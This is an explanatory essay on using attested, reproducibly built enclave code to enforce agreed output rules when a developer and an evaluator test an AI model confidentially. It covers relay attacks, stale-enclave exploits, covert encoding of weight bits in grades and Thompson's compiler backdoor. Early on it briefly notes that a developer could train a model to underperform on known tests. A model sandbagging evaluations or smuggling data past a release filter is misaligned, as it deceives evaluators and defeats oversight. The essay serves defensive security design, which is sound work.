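# Enforcing agreed output rules with attested and formally verified enclave code

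## Why two rivals would agree in advance on what may leave an enclave

In a confidential AI evaluation, the evaluator never sees the model's inner workings and the developer never sees the test. The model and the test both go into an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read, and the test runs there. The parties agree beforehand exactly what the result may contain, and a small program, the release filter, blocks everything else. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on whether two organisations that distrust each other have good reason to trust the filter, and in particular on whether anyone can check it closely enough to rule out messages hidden in the results it releases.

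### What each side stands to lose

The developer is guarding the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence institute RUSI with Google's support, lists seven security risks of letting outsiders test a model. The first is theft of the model, and others include reconstruction of its capabilities, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. Developers respond by restricting access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to do the work properly. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form just to protect the integrity of a benchmark.

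The evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret. Testing a model through the developer's ordinary online interface reveals every question to the developer in plain text. The developer can promise by contract not to log them, but the evaluator cannot check, and the questions could leak even if the developer acts in good faith. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and others, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Deliberate misuse would be worse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knows the tests could train a model to underperform on them, hiding a dangerous ability, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

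States that wanted to check each other's AI systems would face the same problem with higher stakes. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call it the transparency-security tradeoff, because a state believes the openness that would prove its compliance would also make it less secure. The paper sketches a solution similar to the commercial one, in which one party brings its secrets and the other its secret tests to a neutral data centre, and only the verification results leave.

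### What encrypted memory leaves open

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can range from a single process to a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protects data and code even when an attacker controls the operating system. A cloud company that removed the memory modules and read them would find only ciphertext.

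A distant party also needs to know what software is running inside the enclave. The chip therefore produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software loaded into a genuine enclave. The signing key traces back to secrets the manufacturer burned into the chip. The statement identifies the software by its hash, a short, fixed-length string computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The loaded software's hash is called its measurement, and each party compares the reported measurement with the one it expected.

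Neither memory encryption nor attestation restricts what an enclave outputs. An enclave runs whatever program is loaded into it. If that program copies the weights to an outside server, the memory encryption still works and the attestation still reports the correct hash. Trask and colleagues give two examples that involve no hardware failure. If the enclave runs a remote-login service and the firewall is open, an administrator can log in and change the code after the signed hash has gone to the other party. If the enclave runs code that the other party cannot inspect, that code may copy the party's data outside.

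So the guarantee depends on much more than the chip. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the guarantee: the processor and its firmware, the operating system inside the enclave, the software that starts the application, and the application itself. Egress is any path by which data can leave the enclave, most obviously a network connection, but also a log file, an error message or a file on a shared disk.

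In the textbook case, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. They load a short program into an enclave, and both read its source code and check the attestation before sending in their balances. The program outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. This works because both millionaires can read all of the code.

AI developers and evaluators usually cannot read all of each other's code, because the code that runs the model and the code that grades its answers may both contain trade secrets. Each side therefore has to let a program it has not fully read run next to its own secret. Trask and colleagues propose restricting the hidden code to a list of approved operations that cannot send data anywhere, though in their own pilot with a Google model they could not apply this to all of the code. A release filter instead lets the hidden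 code compute anything, but requires all of its output to pass through one small program that both sides have read.

Rivals have to agree in advance on what may leave the enclave because disclosure is irreversible. An evaluator cannot make a developer forget a question, and no court order reliably retrieves a copied file. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that good evaluations may involve retraining the model or looking at its internal activity, and that such open-ended work makes it complicated to specify beforehand which code is approved and which information evaluators receive. The method therefore suits tests whose results the parties can describe in advance.

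### A record of six grades

Suppose a developer and an evaluator agree to test a model in six hazard categories, including cyberattacks and self-harm. Each category receives a grade of pass, fail or inconclusive. These six grades make up the release record, the only message the filter may emit. Transcripts, percentages and free-text comments stay inside the enclave. If the grading code sends the filter anything other than six valid grades, the filter emits nothing.

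Six places with three choices each allow 3⁶ = 729 possible records. A record's capacity, the most information it can carry, is the base-2 logarithm of 729, about 9.5 bits.

Several of the studies on verifying AI agreements rely on small outputs of this kind. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how a developer can be sure that tests it is not allowed to read will not extract more than they should. Their main answer is for the developer to confirm that the tests output very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", which leaves hardly any bandwidth for extraction. The approved program could also let the tests query the model while denying them access to individual weights. A third option is to show the developer more of the tests, but that makes cheating on them easier. The amount released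 can range from a single yes or no to arbitrarily large intermediate results, and Baker and colleagues add that the party with secrets benefits from monitoring the content of what leaves as well as its quantity. The working prototype in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) is near the low end of this range, since its audit code outputs a single aggregated result.

The argument is very strong against bulk theft. Schnabl and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, or some 32 billion bits. At 9.5 bits a record, an evaluator would need more than three billion records to extract that model. But a 128-bit cryptographic key in the same memory would fit into fourteen records, and some secrets are a single bit, such as whether the developer trained on a particular company's data.

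Harack and colleagues describe the underlying problem in a different setting, where one state checks another's declarations about its power grid against its own estimates. The checking state could structure the data it submits so that the answers reveal facts the other state wanted to keep hidden. An evaluator could do the same with a question filed under "self-harm" whose grade depends on some detail of the developer's business. A small output limits how much information leaves in each run, but it doesn't determine what that information reveals. The total is limited only if the parties also cap the number of runs.

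### Who may be cheating

The evaluator's grading code runs close to the weights and may try to send them out directly or, if the filter blocks that, encode a few bits of them in the grades. The developer's code sees every question in plain text and may try to save or transmit them. The developer can also load a tamer model than the one it sells, which leaks nothing but makes the result worthless. Schnabl and colleagues counter this swap by having the enclave sign the result together with hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data, so that one model's grade cannot be presented as another's.

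The host, meaning whoever operates the machine, is another possible attacker, and may be one of the two parties or side with one of them. Schnabl and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept and forge network traffic, take snapshots of memory and roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state. Rollback matters for the six-grade record because a host that could restore an old state and rerun the evaluation might collect a second record when the parties had agreed to one. Schnabl and colleagues reasonably exclude attacks that only stop the service, since the host can always switch the machine off.

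Even code from an honest supplier may contain a bug or a library that somebody else has tampered with. Schnabl and colleagues therefore confine the model and the audit code to a sandbox, a compartment with restricted privileges, so that hostile code in either cannot corrupt the rest of the enclave.

The chip's manufacturer is the one participant everyone ends up trusting. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that running the same evaluation on chips from several vendors helps only partly. The parties could choose afterwards which attestation to believe, but every extra enclave holds another copy of the secrets, and breaking one enclave is enough to leak them.

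The main doubt in the treaty literature is how far that trust is warranted. Scher and Thiergart call secure external evaluation "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but they are unsure that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. NVIDIA did not design its version of the technology to resist advanced physical attacks, and AI chips have not yet had the years of hostile testing that would justify confidence. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclave and related security technologies. Hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip, and replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 processors, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. They allow, however, that present mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because they would place the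 machines in a data centre that both sides inspect and monitor, which makes physical tampering much harder.

The attackers in all three reports are governments. Two companies bound by a contract would normally face weaker attackers, so the doubts matter less for them, although a thief who wants frontier weights may well be a government whoever the contracting parties are. Hardware attacks would also defeat a perfect filter, because an attacker who can read the enclave's memory doesn't need the output.

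### Five claims to establish

Even if the hardware is secure, before the developer uploads its weights or the evaluator uploads its questions, each needs good reason to believe five things. Any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

1. This filter ran. The program that handled the output was the one the parties chose, and not an altered copy or an older version with a known bug.

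2. Both sides know what the filter does. A matching hash shows only that a particular file was loaded. If one party compiled that file and the other has nothing but the hash, the second party has learned that the program is fixed and nothing about its behaviour.

3. Nothing bypasses the filter. A flawless filter is useless if the grading code can open its own network connection, or if a crash writes the test questions to a log that the host can read.

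4. The filter emits only the record. This has to hold for every possible input, including malformed data that hostile code has crafted to confuse it. A filter that checks six grades correctly and then forwards some stray bytes after the sixth has failed.

5. The record hides nothing more. Hostile grading code can ignore the model's answers and choose the six grades so that together they spell out nine bits of the weights. Every field would then be valid, and a filter that satisfied the other four claims would let the record through.

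## How the filter's hash is bound into the attestation

A chain of hashes provides the evidence that an enclave is running the agreed filter. The chain begins when someone builds the filter and ends in a report that the chip signs and each party checks.

*RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, names the roles in this exchange. An Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier checks the Evidence against a policy, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the Attester. In a confidential evaluation, the enclave is the Attester, and the developer and the evaluator are both Relying Parties. Companies often leave the Verifier's job to a cloud provider's attestation service. Two rivals would do better to each run their own Verifier, because whoever runs a Verifier can approve a false enclave.

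### From the build to the decryption key

Once the parties agree on the source code of the six-grade filter, one of them compiles it and packs it into an image, a single file that also contains an operating system and the software for running the model. Both parties then compute the measurement that this image should produce and use it as their reference value. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always compiles to the same file, the other party can check the image by repeating the build and doesn't have to trust it.

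The host starts the enclave from the image. As the host copies in each page of memory, the chip adds the page to a running hash, and it locks the hash when loading finishes. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes this process on AMD's SEV-SNP, which turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. On SEV-SNP, a separate security processor computes the hash, so the host can choose what to load but cannot misreport what it loaded.

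In a virtual machine, the chip often measures only the firmware, the small program that runs first. The firmware hashes the operating system's kernel before starting it, and each layer does the same for the next, up to the application. Tampered firmware could record a false hash for everything above it, so the parties have to check the layers from the bottom up. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system whose firmware is small enough for one expert to read in full.

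Once it is running, the enclave generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. Each party sends it a nonce, a random number that serves only once, and the enclave asks the chip for a signed report that covers the public key and the nonces. Each party then checks four things:

- A chain of certificates leads from the key that signed the report back to the manufacturer, which shows that the chip is genuine.
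- The party's own nonce is there, which shows that the report is new.
- Every measurement equals its reference value.
- Debug mode is off. An attacker can monitor an enclave that runs in debug mode, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns. On some chips the debug setting is a separate field that the measurement does not cover.

The parties send their decryption keys only after this. A large model takes a long time to transfer, so the developer can upload the encrypted weights in advance and hold back the key. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a key management service holds the key. The enclave sends its report to the service, which checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and returns the result. The host carries these messages but cannot read them.

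The service's access rules matter as much as the report. If the developer rents the service from a cloud company, anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can rewrite the release rule and decrypt the weights without an enclave. Running the service on the developer's own machine removes that risk, but the developer must then build it securely and check reports correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider hard engineering. Rivals also benefit from each running their own service, because each can then count how often its key is released. If a developer releases its key once per agreed run, and the filter emits one record and then shuts the enclave down, each run produces at most one record.

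### Where each chip records the filter

The main enclave technologies all measure what the host loads, but they differ in what the measurement covers and in where else the attestation can include a hash.

| Technology | Launch measurement | Place for a separate policy hash | Place for the enclave's key and the nonces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One hash of a single process's initial code, data and layout | A configuration field on newer chips | 64 bytes of report data |
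| Intel TDX | One register for the virtual machine's initial memory | A configuration field set at launch, or one of four runtime registers | 64 bytes of report data |
| AMD SEV-SNP | One hash of the virtual machine's initial memory | 32 bytes of host data, set at launch | 64 bytes of report data |
| AWS Nitro | Separate registers for the whole image, the kernel and the application | A further register that code inside the enclave can extend | Separate fields for a public key, a nonce and other data |

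SGX gives the tightest binding. The enclave is one process, so its measurement covers the filter and the libraries loaded with it, but not the operating system. When the filter runs inside a virtual machine, the measurement also covers a kernel and much other software, all of which the parties have to accept.

TDX's runtime registers record what loads after launch. Software can extend these registers but not overwrite them. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value concatenated with the new component's hash. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they were loaded, and a party can recompute it from a log. SEV-SNP has no such registers in hardware, so measured software has to keep an equivalent record.

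Nitro differs in who signs. Amazon's own hardware produces the attestation, so the company that runs the host also vouches for the enclave.

### Hashing the program or hashing a policy

The parties can write the rules for the release record into the filter, so that the launch measurement covers them. Alternatively, they can put the rules in a separate policy file, record that file's hash in the report, and rely on a measured program to enforce the rules.

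Putting both the code and the rules in the image makes checking simple, because one hash covers both. But even renaming one hazard category would change the hash of an image that includes an operating system, and each party would have to check again that nothing else had changed. If the rules are in a policy file instead, the parties can audit the image once and then read a page of rules for each evaluation.

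Both parties have to check the policy hash together with the measurement of the program that enforces the policy. The hash alone is not enough, because the host could load an image that ignores policies and still enter the agreed policy's hash in the report.

Parma, which Microsoft uses in its Azure cloud, is an example of this enforcement. Customers run containers, which are applications packaged with the files they need. After launch, a measured program inside the virtual machine, called the guest agent, loads the containers on instructions from a host that the customer does not trust. The customer writes a policy listing what the agent may do. The host enters the policy's hash in SEV-SNP's host-data field, which nobody can alter after launch, and passes the policy itself to the virtual machine. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the policy again and compares the two values to detect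 whether the host has swapped the policy.

The policy covers 17 kinds of action, including mounting a disk, starting a program and writing a log. The agent refuses the host's request to mount a disk image unless the image's hash is in the policy. For a confidential evaluation, the policy should deny both logging and dumps of a program's internal state, since either could reveal test questions to the host.

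Johnson and colleagues call the result an inductive proof over all future states. The chip has measured the starting state and every later action must pass a check in the policy, so no sequence of actions can leave the set of states the policy permits. This is a sound argument about what the agent will do if its code is correct, but it is not a machine-checked proof of that code, and it does not cover what an approved container does once it is running.

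Enforcing the policy adds little overhead. On a standard set of processor benchmarks, running inside SEV-SNP reduced performance by about 13 per cent, and the policy checks added less than one per cent to that. Whether to use a policy file therefore depends on how easily people can review it. For the six-grade record, it is probably best to keep the code that checks and writes the record in the image, and to put in the policy only what varies between evaluations, such as the category names and the permitted number of runs.

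### Why the report must contain the enclave's key

If the report contained the right measurement and nonce but no public key, a dishonest host could read the evaluator's tests. The host would run the agreed image in a genuine enclave and set up an ordinary, unprotected machine beside it. When the evaluator contacted the ordinary machine, that machine would pass the nonce to the enclave, collect a valid report and forward it. The report would pass every check. The evaluator would then encrypt its tests with a public key that the ordinary machine supplied, so the host could decrypt them.

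This is a relay attack. The defence is channel binding, in which the enclave puts its public key, or a hash of it, into the part of the report that it fills in itself. The host can still forward the report, but it cannot substitute another key without invalidating the chip's signature, and only the genuine enclave has the matching private key. The ordinary machine can then only carry ciphertext. Johnson and colleagues bind the key this way. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system that does the same when gathering statistics from users' devices. Before sending any data, each device confirms that the enclave itself generated the key-exchange values.

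Anyone who extracts an attestation key from a chip can defeat channel binding by signing a report with any measurement and any public key. *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn, 2023) assumes an attacker who has already compromised some machines. In its protocol, the certificate that accompanies each report identifies the individual chip, so a party could accept reports only from a machine it has reason to trust.

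### The binding as a signed list

The complete binding is a list of values under one signature:

A = Sign(F, P, M, T, n, K)

F is the measurement of the image that contains the filter, and P is the hash of the policy. M is the hash of the model, T is the hash of the tests and grading code, n stands for the parties' nonces, and K is the enclave's public key.

Each omission allows a particular fraud. Without F, the host can run a different program, and without P, it can run the right program under different rules. Without M, the developer can present one model's grades as another's. Without T, somebody can swap in an easier test. Without n, the host can replay an old report, and without K, it can mount the relay attack.

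Antonino and colleagues describe Intel's SGX report as containing a measurement, information about the platform, some data from the enclave, and a signature. Everything in this list except F and P has to share the field for the enclave's data, which is only 64 bytes on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. The enclave therefore hashes the remaining values together, puts that hash in the report and sends the values alongside it. It must encode the values in a fixed format before hashing them, with a label and a length for each, because otherwise two different lists could produce the same string of bytes.

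The enclave cannot hash the model and the tests until it has them, and neither party will release its secret before seeing a report, so the enclave issues two reports. The first covers F, P, n and K, and the parties send their decryption keys once they are satisfied with it. The second adds M, T and the release record. K appears in both, so the parties can tell that the same enclave produced them.

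### Three ways to leak behind a correct hash

The easiest mistake is to let the filter read its settings after launch. If the filter loaded the list of hazard categories from a file on the host's disk, the host could lengthen the list from six entries to six thousand, and the filter would release six thousand grades with its measurement unchanged. Environment variables and start-up commands carry the same risk.

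One remedy is to bind the settings to the attestation. In the PAPAYA system, the attestation report includes a hash of the parameters that the enclave received at start-up. In Google's design, a program signs its privacy-related settings with an attested key, and the key service compares them with the policy before it releases anything. The other remedy is to write a program that stays safe whatever settings it receives. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that accepts unmeasured parameters from the operator while it runs. The program is public, so auditors can confirm that no choice of parameters weakens its privacy guarantee.

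Code that loads after measurement is harder to handle. Johnson and colleagues describe a host that starts exactly the containers a customer expects, waits until the enclave has received the customer's secret, and then adds another container that lets an attacker in. The attestation report was accurate when the customer read it. A runtime register would record the addition, but the customer would see it only in a later report, after sending the secret.

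The evaluator's grading code is secret and arrives after launch, so a confidential evaluation cannot forbid late loading outright. The parties can include the code's hash in T, which commits the evaluator to that code without showing the developer what it does. They also have to confine the code so that its output can leave only through the filter.

An old version of the filter can remain a risk after the parties replace it. Suppose they find that version 1 mishandles malformed grades and replace it with version 2. Version 1 can still run, and the chip will still sign an accurate report about it. If a key service still accepts version 1's measurement, an attacker can load the old filter, obtain the decryption key and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

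Attestation cannot prevent this, because a measurement identifies a program but does not show whether it is still safe. Each party has to delete the old reference value from every service that might release a key. SGX also allows a party to accept any program signed by a particular supplier, which makes the problem worse because the supplier signed version 1 too. The safest rule for an evaluation is to accept one exact measurement and withdraw it when the run ends.

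AMD's security processor derives its signing key from secrets in the chip and the current firmware version, so outdated firmware cannot sign as though it were up to date. This protects the parties only if they set a minimum firmware version, as Daly and colleagues do in their key-release policy.

### What happens after launch

Even the right version of the filter, with the right settings, can be corrupted while it is running. The measurement covers only the code and data that the enclave started with. If hostile grading code sends the filter an overlong message that overwrites part of its memory, the filter may behave differently, but any report the enclave requests afterwards will contain the same launch measurement.

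In *EXIA*, Huang, Kao and colleagues divide such attacks into those that inject new code, those that redirect the existing code, and those that change only its data. All begin with an input the user did not expect, so EXIA keeps a running hash of every input to the program. It keeps this hash in a more privileged part of the enclave, which a compromised program cannot alter. The user computes the hash of the correct inputs and compares it with the reported one. The overhead was small in tests, at about 0.5 per cent for training a language model with 124 million parameters.

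This works when the verifier knows all the inputs, but between rivals, the developer doesn't know the tests and the evaluator doesn't know the weights. They could exchange hashes of their inputs, but a matching hash would show only that the enclave received what the other party sent, and the other party may be the attacker.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise lists malicious images, vulnerable code inside the enclave and applications that log their users' data as threats that confidential computing does not protect against. The parties can gain confidence about the filter's later behaviour only by examining its code and considering every input it might receive.

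### Attestable Audits

Attestable Audits, a prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built on Nitro enclaves, follows the two-report pattern. The first report contains the enclave's public key, and the enclave publishes the second with the audit result before it shuts down.

Before the audit, an enclave can also compress a model that would not otherwise fit and sign a report linking the original's hash to the smaller version's. After the audit, a member of the public can use the model in another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and stops if it doesn't. Each answer comes with a report linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

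According to the paper's text, the second report binds the result to the model and the audit, but in the published pseudocode the enclave passes only the hashes of the model and the audit to the chip and publishes the result separately. If the pseudocode were implemented as printed, the host could replace a fail with a pass. Adding the result to the list of signed values prevents this. The pseudocode also omits replay protection, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge.

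The prototype's tests used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; XSum, a summarization task; and ToxicChat, a set of prompts meant to provoke offensive replies. The enclave had four processor cores and no GPU.

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
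| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a short piece of text, typically about four characters. The enclave takes about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, while the GPU takes roughly eight minutes. Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost over a GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside any enclave. At their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU.

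Most of this overhead comes from the lack of a GPU, and very little comes from the protection. The enclave ran only a tenth slower than the same number of cores without one, and it cost twice as much mainly because Nitro required a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in confidential computing to bring the overhead down to about five times.

The model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU when the GPU ran it at normal precision than when the enclave ran the compressed version. A signed link between the two models' hashes proves that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike, so a grade for the compressed model is weaker evidence about the full one.

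### Google's confidential federated computations

Google uses key release in production on a much larger scale. Its system trains models and gathers statistics from data on people's phones without letting Google's staff see the data. Phones upload encrypted data, and a long-lived enclave, which Eichner and colleagues call the ledger, controls the decryption keys.

Each phone first checks the ledger's attestation and an access policy, which lists every program that may ever process the upload. The phone then encrypts its data with a one-time key, encrypts that key with the ledger's public key, and ties the policy to the result so that nobody can replace it later. When another enclave wants to process the data, it sends the ledger the encrypted key and its own attestation. The ledger releases the key only if the attestation matches a program and settings listed in the policy. Phones therefore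 need to check only the ledger and the policy themselves.

Policies also limit how often a program may use the data. In an example from Eichner and colleagues, one program selects some of the data and a second sums it, adding random noise to hide individuals. Each may run only once. Otherwise, an operator could repeat the second step many times and average the noise away. The operator can't get around the limit by restarting the ledger, because the ledger keeps its record of past uses in memory together with the private keys needed to read the uploads, and a restart would destroy both.

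*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) reports a production version that uses this approach to study how people use generative AI. The newer system of Daly and colleagues, which trains the language models behind Google's phone keyboard, combines a measured image with a separate policy. The policy contains the full text of the permitted Python program and reference values for the firmware, the kernel, the system files and the program that runs the Python code. That last program is measured and runs only the Python code in the policy.

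When a system limits the number of runs, an honest operator still needs to restart after a crash, but a dishonest one could stage a crash to obtain the same result twice. Daly and colleagues solve this by making the release of a result and an update to the key service's records a single step, so neither can happen without the other. Suppose a training program saves its progress after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes during round 206, it may restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205. It may not go back further, since that would release the round-200 model a second time with fresh noise.

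The same mechanism would work for the six-grade record. Once the enclave released a record, the key service's state would show the release, so a host could not get another record by rolling the enclave back.

The production results suggest that this checking is practical. For a Japanese keyboard model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, whereas the older system used 8.5 million phones over 38 days. An English model trained in three weeks instead of two months and matched the existing model on typing speed, with a privacy-loss limit one third as large. But these models had at most 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues say that much larger ones may need GPUs.

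The guarantees depend on the enclaves being secure. Eichner and colleagues leave physical attacks, side channels such as timing, and processor flaws out of scope in the first version of their design. People also have to be able to read the policies. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) lists this as an open challenge, because a policy has to govern complicated privacy algorithms running across many machines and still be simple enough to convince an outside researcher.

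## How both sides learn what code the hash stands for

An evaluator who has only the hash cannot tell a filter that follows the agreed rules from one that copies every test question to the host's disk, even when the measurement matches its reference value. Distrust, a security company that builds enclave software, considers a hash meaningless to anyone who cannot establish which source code produced it.

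Source code is the text that programmers write and reviewers read. A compiler translates it into machine code, which the processor runs. An attacker who interferes with the translation can make the machine code malicious while the source code still looks harmless. This happened to SolarWinds, whose Orion software many US government offices used. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) recounts how attackers inserted malicious code while the company was building Orion. The resulting breach reached several branches of the government and became public in December 2020.

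### Building the same file twice

Each side can learn what code the hash stands for by repeating a reproducible build itself. Under Lamb and Zacchiroli's definition, a build is reproducible if it gives exactly the same bytes on any machine once the versions of the source code and everything the build depends on are fixed.

For the six-grade filter, the parties would list everything that goes into the image, including the filter's source, the libraries, the kernel, the compiler and the build script, and record a hash for each. This step, called pinning, prevents anyone from quietly substituting a different library. Each party then downloads its own copies, checks them against the list and builds the image on its own machine. If the two images match, each party has derived its reference value from source code it could read.

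Most software doesn't build this way without some work, because details of the builder's machine get into the finished file. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe the common causes and their remedies:

| What varies | How it gets into the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | The program records when somebody compiled it | Use the date of the last change to the source |
| Folder names | Error messages include the builder's own folders | Record only relative locations |
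| File order | The build combines files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort them first |
| Ownership | An archive stores the builder's user name | Set a fixed owner |
| Chance | Parallel tasks finish in a different order each time | Sort the results and fix any random seeds |
| Unused memory | Gaps in the file contain leftover data | Fill them with zeros |

Dates are by far the most common cause of mismatched hashes. If the filter contains its build date, images built on Monday and Tuesday will have unrelated hashes, even though the programs behave identically.

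An embedded signing key causes more trouble. A Linux kernel build can generate a new random key pair, put the public key into the kernel and use the private key to sign add-on modules. Two honest builds will then never match. The parties could make them match by sharing one private key, but anyone who held it could sign a malicious module that the kernel would accept after launch. It is safer to compile the necessary modules into the kernel, which then needs no such key, and to keep any signature on the finished image in a separate file.

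Experience with Debian, a large Linux distribution, suggests that reproducible builds are practical at scale. Volunteers built every package twice, on systems they had made as different as possible. They varied more than 30 conditions. For example, they set the second system's clock 18 months ahead and reversed the order of the files. By 2021, over 95 per cent of more than 30,000 packages built reproducibly.

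*Kettle* (2026), a paper on software provenance, points out that a single component that fails to build reproducibly breaks the guarantee. If each of 100 randomly chosen packages has a 95 per cent chance of building reproducibly, the chance that all of them do is under one per cent. The parties would choose packages they knew to be reproducible, but the arithmetic is still a good reason to keep the image small. Reproducible builds are far from routine in confidential evaluation, and the 2026 pilot by Trask and colleagues did not use them.

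### What a match or a mismatch proves

If the hashes differ, according to Lamb and Zacchiroli, either the build is not reproducible or somebody has tampered with a build machine. The parties cannot tell which from the hashes alone, because a changed date and a back door both produce a completely different hash. They have to compare the built files, using a tool such as diffoscope, which unpacks both and shows the differences in readable form.

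Some projects accept differences between builds as long as somebody explains and documents them, and *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) calls this "accountable builds". This is a reasonable compromise for ordinary software but a poor one between rivals, since an attacker could hide one harmful change among hundreds of harmless ones. The parties should probably withhold their secrets until the images match exactly.

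With many independent builders, users can accept the hash that most of them report. Two parties can't settle a disagreement by majority, but they don't need to, because each can refuse to proceed with an image that differs from the one it built.

A match proves that both parties obtained the same file from the same inputs, but it is useful only if they built the file separately. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) makes this point about public software, where many programs are reproducible but very few independent verifiers rebuild them. F-Droid, an Android app store, is an exception. Its verification server tests every app after publication, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026). Rivals are in a better position than the public because each has a strong motive to rebuild the code.

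If an exact match proves too difficult, the parties can rely on a signed record of a single build. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, mentions services such as GitHub Actions, which build the software and sign a statement about the result. Kettle also proposes attested builds. With this approach, the parties don't have to remove every variation between builds, but the builder becomes part of the trusted computing base.

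### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Pinning means both parties use the same compiler, so if the compiler inserts a back door, it inserts the same one into both images and the hashes still match.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, demonstrated this kind of attack in a 1984 lecture. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the idea ten years earlier in a security study for the US Air Force. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explains that Thompson first changed the Unix C compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret way in for him. He then made it recognise its own source code and add both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After that he could delete the changes from the source, and anyone who recompiled the clean source with the corrupted compiler would get another corrupted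 compiler. He also altered the tool that people would have used to examine the machine code. He tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed.

Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A claims to be the result of compiling its own source code S with itself. The check needs an unrelated compiler T and has three steps:

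1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X.
2. Compile S again, this time with X, to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A, byte by byte.

If A is clean, A and X are both translations of S. Their machine code differs because different compilers produced it, but they do the same job, so they give the same output when they compile S. When a clean A compiles S, it reproduces itself, so Y should equal A exactly. If A contains Thompson's back door and T wasn't corrupted in the same way, X won't have the back door and Y will differ from A.

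When an older compiler produced A, the first step uses that compiler's source instead. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers. These included a Lisp compiler with a deliberate back door and, after several failed attempts, GCC, a large C compiler widely used in industry.

The method suits rivals because each can choose its own T. An attacker would then have to corrupt the original compiler and both sides' choices of T. But the check shows only that a compiler matches its source code. Wheeler warns separately about malicious source code written to look harmless, and neither a second compiler nor a reproducible build would expose that.

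Another approach, bootstrapping, avoids starting with an existing compiler. It starts with a seed, a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, and uses it to build a slightly more capable tool from source. That tool builds the next, and so on up to a modern compiler. StageX, a Linux distribution that Distrust created and helps maintain, builds all its packages this way and makes them reproducible.

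Bootstrapping does not seem to be a definitive protection against Thompson's attack, although *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) calls it one. The parties still have to read the source code of every stage, and the seed has to run on a processor. Thompson said he could have hidden his back door in microcode, where it would be harder to find.

### What stays closed

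Microcode is the layer inside a processor that translates machine code instructions into the chip's own operations. The manufacturer can change it with an update. Other closed code runs on the security processor that measures an enclave and signs its reports. Distrust describes such firmware as proprietary and often available only as vendor-signed machine code. Some of the hardware is designed to destroy itself if anyone opens it for inspection.

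Two rivals can therefore rebuild every part of their image and still depend on firmware they cannot rebuild. They can check the firmware's version to learn which release is running, but not what it does. Publishing the source code would help if outsiders could reproduce the signed file from it.

Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle to using enclaves for AI treaties. Open firmware would not remove it entirely, because reports would still depend on the manufacturer's keys. Anyone who could certify new keys in the manufacturer's name could forge a report as easily as someone who had stolen a chip's own key.

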